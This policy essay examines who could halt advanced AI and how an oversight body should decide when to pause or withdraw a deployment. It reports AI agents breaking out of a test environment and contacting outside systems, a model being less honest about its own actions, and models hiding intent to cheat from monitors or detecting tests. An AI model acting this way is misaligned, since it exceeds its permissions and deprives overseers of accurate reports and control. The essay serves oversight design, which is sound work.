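In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors leaving AGI to companies and letting the world buy shares in them. He gives the example of a single American company whose shareholders include individuals, investment funds and foreign governments. No country could hold more than perhaps 20 percent. Some shares would carry far more votes than others, and only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy them.

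The host government would keep the power to halt a model, even if foreign governments owned shares in the company. It could block a product or shut down the development of more advanced models until they met its safety and security standards. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom also mentions a mechanism that would remotely disable critical hardware if enough keyholders agreed, such as any five out of eight. This would let outsiders stop the company against the host's wishes, but he offers it only as a possibility.

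His main argument against a nationalised project is that even a perfectly democratic American one would exclude the roughly 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He expects foreign governments that own part of the leading company to be less hostile to it and less inclined to race against it.

This is a better argument about who should benefit from AGI than about who should be able to stop it. A pause would cost every shareholder money, so selling shares to more governments would give more of them a reason to oppose one, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have no shareholders to satisfy. The host would also promise not to nationalise the company, and investors might argue in court that an indefinite shutdown amounted to nationalisation.

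### An off switch for the whole world

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects that if anyone uses current methods to build AI much more intelligent than people, it will cause human extinction. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, technology and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI development. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build the switch together and decide later whether to use it. The idea has support inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

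MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes the power to halt in detail and would use it immediately. It would stop the training of more capable models, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models, so the treaty is not designed to withdraw one already in service. It limits the number of calculations used in training because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

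| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

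The treaty's ban begins at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek used about three times that amount to train its V3 model. If inspectors saw worrying behaviour during a permitted run, the treaty's technical body could pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it judged them safe.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Each country would register the chips in its clusters, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, because chips that can report reliably on their own use are not ready.

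The limits on chips and training are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore break the rules only slowly.

Better training methods would gradually weaken limits based on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² calculations to match a model that needs 10²⁴ today, without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews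 with researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues regret this restriction but consider it unavoidable. It is likely to be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without using a data centre.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both countries would have to agree to the council's decisions, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

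These rules make it easier to prevent a training run than to stop one. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission at the start. But China could apparently veto an order from the technical body to pause a Chinese run already under way, and the United States could do the same for an American run. Exempting pause orders from the veto would fix this.

Scher and colleagues propose that the halt end when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they leave the details open. Possible conditions include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with unemployment.

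### OpenAI's international body

OpenAI's leaders want something less drastic. On 8 June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI projects and reduce the risk of catastrophe in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One goal would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep up. The proposal takes up one paragraph of a post mostly about making AI widely available. It does not specify the organisation's members, what would trigger a slowdown, how the organisation would enforce it or when it would end.

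Altman and Pachocki argue that competition between companies and countries is hard to escape. Semafor reported that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had also said that year that slowing down would be safer, but that they could not do it alone.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that Altman, in a July article for the Financial Times, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share AI technology with countries and companies that followed its rules. In September Pachocki called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reported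 in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Three days later Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should agree on "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane, Altman and Pachocki did not say in these statements who could order a slowdown or halt.

The US government does not appear to have replied directly to the June post, but a week earlier Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he was more open to working with other countries on specific threats, such as cyberattacks.

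Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the nearest thing to a government response, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. Støre said they were responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call mentions no response to a crossed threshold except a meeting of governments, which is weaker than the coordinated slowdown that OpenAI's leaders described. It does not ask anyone to slow research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru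 menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the statement at its launch, but those of the United States, China and Britain did not. The statement is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he told Politico that he was keeping other options open so that countries would not reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. The UN already has two new AI bodies, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement.

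Governments can create an institution quickly when they want to. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency, which governments founded soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That example also fits the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis.

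### Countries that refuse and chips that nobody declares

A halt that covered only one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. Their proposal would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, while countries that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and a ban on buying AI chips. Altman's forum would also use access to technology as an incentive. That might persuade a country that needs American models, but would do little to persuade China, which trains its own.

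Hastings-Woodhouse plans for the period after the United States has paused and China has not. American officials would tell China about the pause, ideally show it evidence of the dangerous ability, and propose a treaty. She also wants a national laboratory to start developing ways to verify such a treaty, since neither country would otherwise trust the other to comply.

Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that banned computing leaves no such physical trace in a data centre. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would therefore monitor how known chips are used. Governments would look for undeclared chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. These methods would probably expose a very large data centre. A government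 that scattered its chips among many small sites would be harder to catch, but training across those sites would be slower.

If a country openly broke the treaty, the others could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to destroy. That would strengthen the threat of disruption, but it would also give governments a reason not to declare their chips. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war.

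### Who would hold the power

Each design would concentrate power to control a dangerous technology. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to the rest of the government. She treats the wider danger of a government monopoly on AGI as beyond her scope, though she says the project should be prepared to use emergency shutdowns or even military force against an attempted coup by its own members. A more ordinary problem is that a president might want to ignore the board. The law would support the board, but the project's staff would answer to the government. They also could not threaten to leave for a rival American project, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, because none would exist.

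MIRI's treaty would give two governments control over rules for the whole world. Scher and colleagues answer that it centralises only what is necessary, that a small council can act quickly, and that the United States and China would dominate any workable agreement anyway. Their answer is realistic, but other countries would have to give up advanced AI training without a vote on when they could resume it. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. Altman and Pachocki warn against letting a few companies or governments hold too much power, but a US-led forum that decided who received the technology would itself hold a great deal of power.

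### Pressure never to stop or never to restart

People with the power to halt a project may be reluctant to use it while a rival is close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating those who estimate the risks from those who manage the project. She also proposes keeping the analysts who track China's progress apart from the developers, who might exaggerate it to justify going faster. She notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. These measures would give the board better evidence but would not make a government more willing to fall behind.

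MIRI's own argument for acting now implies that if governments built an off switch but kept postponing the decision to use it, the switch would become less effective every year. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which is more intrusive, and that by then there would be more chips to find.

Ending a halt could be just as hard. Scher and colleagues defend a long one because they think people may get only one chance to align an AI capable of taking over. They accept that a shorter pause, in which AI systems did much of the safety research, might work, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". Under their treaty, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to agree to a change, even after most experts thought it safe to resume development. A country that was behind when the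 halt began would have an obvious reason to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse's project could also stay paused for years if researchers could not write an adequate safety case, and she thinks it should accept that delay.

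## How an oversight body should decide that a deployment has failed

An oversight body can halt an acceptable system (a false stop) or leave a dangerous one running (a missed stop). The order against Claude Fable 5 looks like a false stop. OpenAI missed a stop when it let its tests continue in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To avoid both mistakes, an oversight body has to know what kind of failure it is looking for and how much evidence each response needs.

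### Four kinds of failure

A deployment has most obviously failed when the system has hurt somebody. The body then needs to establish what happened and whether the system caused the harm, which can take years. A court hearing the lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example, has to separate the model's influence from everything else in a suicidal person's life. But the body doesn't have to settle the cause before it acts. If the harm is continuing, the body should use the narrowest measure that would end it and investigate afterwards. It should also compare the system with whatever would replace it, since a driverless car that occasionally hits people may still be safer than a human driver.

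A deployment can also fail before anyone is hurt, if an assumption that made it seem safe turns out to be false. OpenAI assumed that its test environment would keep its agents out of other companies' computers. One solid counterexample can disprove an assumption like this. The body should then pause whatever depended on the assumption and let other uses continue, without having to show that any damage followed. Some counterexamples matter much more than others, which is why Anthropic and its partners are drafting criteria for scoring jailbreaks.

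Sometimes people lose the ability to monitor or correct a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model becomes harder to monitor if, for example, it stops writing down that it intends to cheat. The best way to test the monitors is to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it they catch. A clean record proves little once the monitors have stopped working, so the oversight body should act before an incident occurs, either by limiting what the model may do or by returning to a version that the monitors can follow. A company that misleads its regulator, as California accused Cruise of doing, causes a similar loss of oversight.

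OpenAI's leaders now treat people's ability to monitor models as a condition for building more capable ones. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes an exception for the risk that a model could get around oversight, in which case it extends to some internal models.

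Finally, a system may be safe and closely monitored but fail to do what its owner deployed it to do. To show this, the body needs to compare the system's results with the original goal and with what people achieved before they had it. This kind of failure is usually not an emergency, so the owner can give users notice and help them move to something else, or find a narrower use that the system is good at.

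### What led public agencies to cancel automated systems

Governments have cancelled many automated systems, and these cases give some evidence of how people recognise failure in practice. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) studied these cancellations for the Data Justice Lab, a research group. They looked at software that assists or replaces officials in making decisions, such as tools for detecting benefit fraud, scoring the risks facing families and predicting crime. They searched for cases, analysed documents and interviewed people in several countries. They found 61 paused or cancelled systems in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022).

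According to the group's summary, quoted by the lawyers Whittaker and Taylor, agencies gave up some of these systems because they had not met their goals, some because they had done serious harm, and others because they had met with strong opposition. People may oppose a useful system or defend a harmful one, so opposition alone does not show that a system has failed. But campaigners, journalists and claimants can make an agency confront a failure that it would otherwise ignore. A model used only by its developer's staff has no such critics, so its overseer has to look for failures more actively.

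Redden and colleagues studied only systems that agencies had paused or cancelled, so their cases cannot show how many failing systems stayed in use or how often an agency gave up a good one. Most of these tools were much simpler than a frontier model. In an article for the University of Southampton, the researchers add that the people affected rarely get to decide democratically whether and how governments use such systems. A body of only technical experts could easily overlook that complaint.

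### Safety cases as a list of things that could be false

A developer can make failure easier to recognise by writing a safety case beforehand that explains why it believes a system is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one at each checkpoint. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a safety case covers deployment in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four parts: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An overseer can check each part and may find, for instance, that a test result was wrong or that the developer gave internet access to a model whose safety case assumed it had none.

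On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. The proposal covers technical safeguards, the management of training runs, and incident investigation.

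The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would penalise models that cheat on their training tasks and track whether models can tell that they are being tested. They would also use partly trained models to attack the test environment and find its weak points. To help investigators, they would keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

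Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, such as to train or grade another model. Otherwise, a reset could remove the faulty model but leave its influence on other models.

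An overseer could use a safety case without having to prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose the safety case claims that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and an agent then contacts an outside chatbot, as one of OpenAI's did on 20 September. The claim is false, so the overseer should ask whether the rest of the argument holds without it. Training might continue while engineers block that access if a separate monitor would have stopped the agent before it did any damage, but it should stop if the argument depended entirely on isolation.

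This is harder with a real safety case, which may contain many connected claims. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one that covered nine ways a model could cause harm. It included arguments for a few dozen small claims, then a couple of pages on each of the nine explaining why the risk was low. A single false claim could weaken several of those explanations. Developers should record which arguments depend on which claims, so an overseer can quickly see what a new finding affects.

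In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced model safe. He worries about relying on lists of risks, which cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes. Finally, he would count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. An oversight body should adopt this rule, because a blocked attempt can disprove a claim about a model's alignment as well as a successful one can.

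OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says the Safety and Security Committee may oversee these decisions, but not that the committee must approve them.

A failed safety claim need not end a model's development. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. But OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base, according to the Journal's report, which thezvi quotes.

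### Weighing the cost of a pause

A simple rule can help a body decide whether its evidence justifies a pause. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, L the loss that a pause would avert if it is, and C the cost of pausing. The body should pause when

p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

Suppose a two-day pause would cost $360 million, roughly what Anthropic would lose by halting all sales for that long, and an unsafe system would do $2 billion of damage in those two days. The body should then pause the system if it thinks the probability that the system is unsafe is at least 360 / 2,000, or 18 percent. Now suppose permanent withdrawal would cost $6 billion and, if the system is unsafe, avert $10 billion of later damage. The body would need to be at least 60 percent sure that the system is unsafe before withdrawing it. If it is 30 percent sure, it should pause the system but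 not withdraw it permanently.

The body should count only the damage that a pause would prevent. If thieves have already copied a model's weights, closing the developer's service will not stop them, so a pause may prevent little damage even though the danger is great. The body must also weigh the harm a pause would do to customers as well as to the developer. A hospital, for example, might lose a tool it relies on. A company board will tend to give more weight to its own lost sales than to damage to strangers, and so pause too rarely. A regulator may pause too often, because the public will blame it for a disaster, while the company will lose the revenue during a pause.

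This rule ignores whether people can recover from a loss. A 10 percent chance of losing $20 billion and a 0.01 percent chance of losing $20 trillion both give an expected loss of $2 billion, but the second could permanently damage the world economy. For harm on that scale, an oversight body should set a maximum acceptable probability, whatever a pause costs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable".

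Usually nobody knows p with much confidence. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. A body can still apply the rule to a range of estimates. If experts' estimates run from 25 to 40 percent, all are above the 18 percent threshold, so the body should pause. If they run from 5 to 40 percent, the body needs better evidence, and a short pause may be the safest way to get it.

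The threshold can be much lower if testers can learn something during a pause. In the same illustration, suppose that testers could determine for certain whether the system is unsafe, but only while it is offline. If they found it unsafe, the body would spend $6 billion on withdrawal to avert the later $10 billion of damage, a net gain of $4 billion. The pause is then worth p × ($2 billion + $4 billion), and the threshold falls from 18 percent to 6 percent. Real tests are less conclusive, so the reduction would be smaller. There would be no reduction if testers could learn as much while the system was running.

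### Tripwires and false alarms

It is hard to estimate probabilities calmly while customers and executives demand that a system stay online. An overseer can avoid some of this pressure by choosing a tripwire in advance, an event that automatically leads to a pause or a review. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions.

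Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay development or release if it does not. People who disagree about how soon such an ability will appear can still agree on what should happen when it does, but they also have to agree on how to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss some gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reported that outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores.

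A tripwire can also count incidents. As an illustration, suppose that one serious incident a month is tolerable. If incidents happen independently at that average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any particular number in a month. The chance of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9 percent.

Four incidents would be a good reason to suspect that the true rate has risen. But even if it hasn't, each monthly check has a 1.9 percent chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.981¹², or about 21 percent. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real increases.

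| Illustrative tripwire | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Detects a tripled rate within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more incidents | 1.9% | 21% | 73% |
| Five or more incidents | 0.4% | 4% | 46% |

The lower tripwire is better if it leads only to a quick review, since a false alarm then does little harm. The higher one makes more sense if crossing it shuts down a service that many people need. Neither is suitable for the worst incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company, where a body should act after the first one.

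Incidents caused by AI agents may not be independent, because one fault could affect hundreds of copies of a model at once. The oversight body must decide whether to count that as one incident or hundreds. More use of a model will also produce more incidents even if the model has not changed, so a rate per million tasks is more informative than a monthly total.

Better reporting can also raise the incident count. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised to report such cases more systematically. An incident need not cause harm to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI warned that the six cases did not show how often its models behave this way. An overseer would need to know that rate to set a tripwire, so it should first have the developer record incidents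 consistently for some months.

### How many votes it should take

An oversight body with several members also has to decide how many of them must agree. Suppose five members vote independently and each is right 90 percent of the time.

| Votes needed to stop | False stop, if the system is safe | Missed stop, if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
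| Four | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

If one vote is enough to stop a system, a five-member body will stop a safe one unless all five members judge it correctly. If each member is independently right 90 percent of the time, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If stopping a system takes three votes, the body makes a mistake only when at least three members are wrong.

These figures support a lower bar for pausing than for decommissioning. A member who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to vote for a stop when the system is unsafe as when it is safe. Opposing votes cancel out, so a 3–2 vote for a stop multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and a 4–1 vote multiplies them by 9³, or 729. If the chance of danger was 10 percent before the vote, a 3–2 result raises it to 50 percent and a 4–1 result to about 99 percent. In the earlier illustration, the thresholds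 were 18 percent for a pause and 60 percent for permanent withdrawal, so three votes would justify a pause but permanent withdrawal would need four.

It may also make sense to let one member order a very short pause, because that member may have seen evidence that the others have not. At $180 million a day, a four-hour pause would cost $30 million. Even if members wrongly ordered one in 41 percent of reviews of safe systems, the average cost would be about $12 million per review. During the pause, the full body could examine the evidence and vote on whether to continue.

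Real members are not independent, because they read the same reports, hear the same briefings and influence one another in discussion. If all five rely entirely on one report that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the body will be wrong 10 percent of the time whatever its voting rule. OpenAI's directors had this problem in 2023, when most of the screenshots in the memo against Altman came from one executive. Members can make their judgments more independent by consulting different sources and writing down their views before they meet.

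### Preparing the response before release

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed that developers prepare for cases where checks before release fall short, either because a dangerous model is already in use or because one becomes dangerous later. Drawing on how organisations respond to computer break-ins, they recommended preparing a range of corrections, from restrictions on particular users or abilities to a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated measures follow a similar approach.

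Under the framework, developers should keep control of access to their models, have a team ready to carry out corrections, and agree with business customers that such corrections are allowed. The agreement with customers is easy to neglect, but a developer that fears breaking a contract may hesitate in an emergency. The framework does not work for models with published weights.

Since then, developers have begun to set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag an incident. The company aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These deadlines may suit public disclosure but are far too long for a decision to pause. An oversight body should receive serious reports on the day staff make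 them.

Under international rules, aviation accident investigators try to establish what happened and prevent it from happening again, not to assign blame, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told The Straits Times in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. An AI overseer could similarly encourage people to report their own mistakes promptly by protecting those who do. It would still need to penalize concealment, or companies could benefit from saying nothing.

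### A procedure for stopping and restarting

An oversight body could combine these methods in seven steps. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Before release, the body and the developer agree on triggers. These could include a false claim in the safety case, a failed test of the monitors, a set rate of incidents or one very serious incident. They also agree who will report each trigger and how quickly.

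2. The body obtains evidence that does not come only from the developer's managers. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside groups access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, is checking claims such as whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its public reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An overseer should receive the full versions.

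3. The burden of proof changes with the length of the stop. For a short pause, the body needs to show only that a trigger has occurred or that p probably exceeds C / L. To restart, the developer must show that it has dealt with the problem, because it has the best access to the system. For permanent withdrawal, the burden returns to the body. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes, already works in a similar way.

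4. The developer keeps a fallback service ready, such as an earlier model or a version without the dangerous ability. It tests the fallback with hospitals and other essential users before an emergency. This lowers C, so the body can afford to act on weaker evidence.

5. Every pause has a time limit. One member's order might last four hours and a majority's order 14 days, with each extension requiring a new vote and an up-to-date account of the evidence. After 90 days, the body chooses between a restart, a restricted use, an archive and permanent withdrawal, so that a pause does not become permanent merely because nobody made a decision.

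6. The developer can appeal to somebody who did not take part in the decision. The pause normally stays in force during the appeal, but the developer sees the evidence against it, with only truly dangerous details withheld. It can appeal again whenever it has important new evidence.

7. The body publishes restart criteria within a few days of the pause, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The developer has to fix the fault, replay the incidents that exposed it, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and pass new tests that it has not seen in advance. The system then returns in stages, first to a small group whose use the monitors can follow closely. The body adds further conditions only if new evidence reveals another problem.
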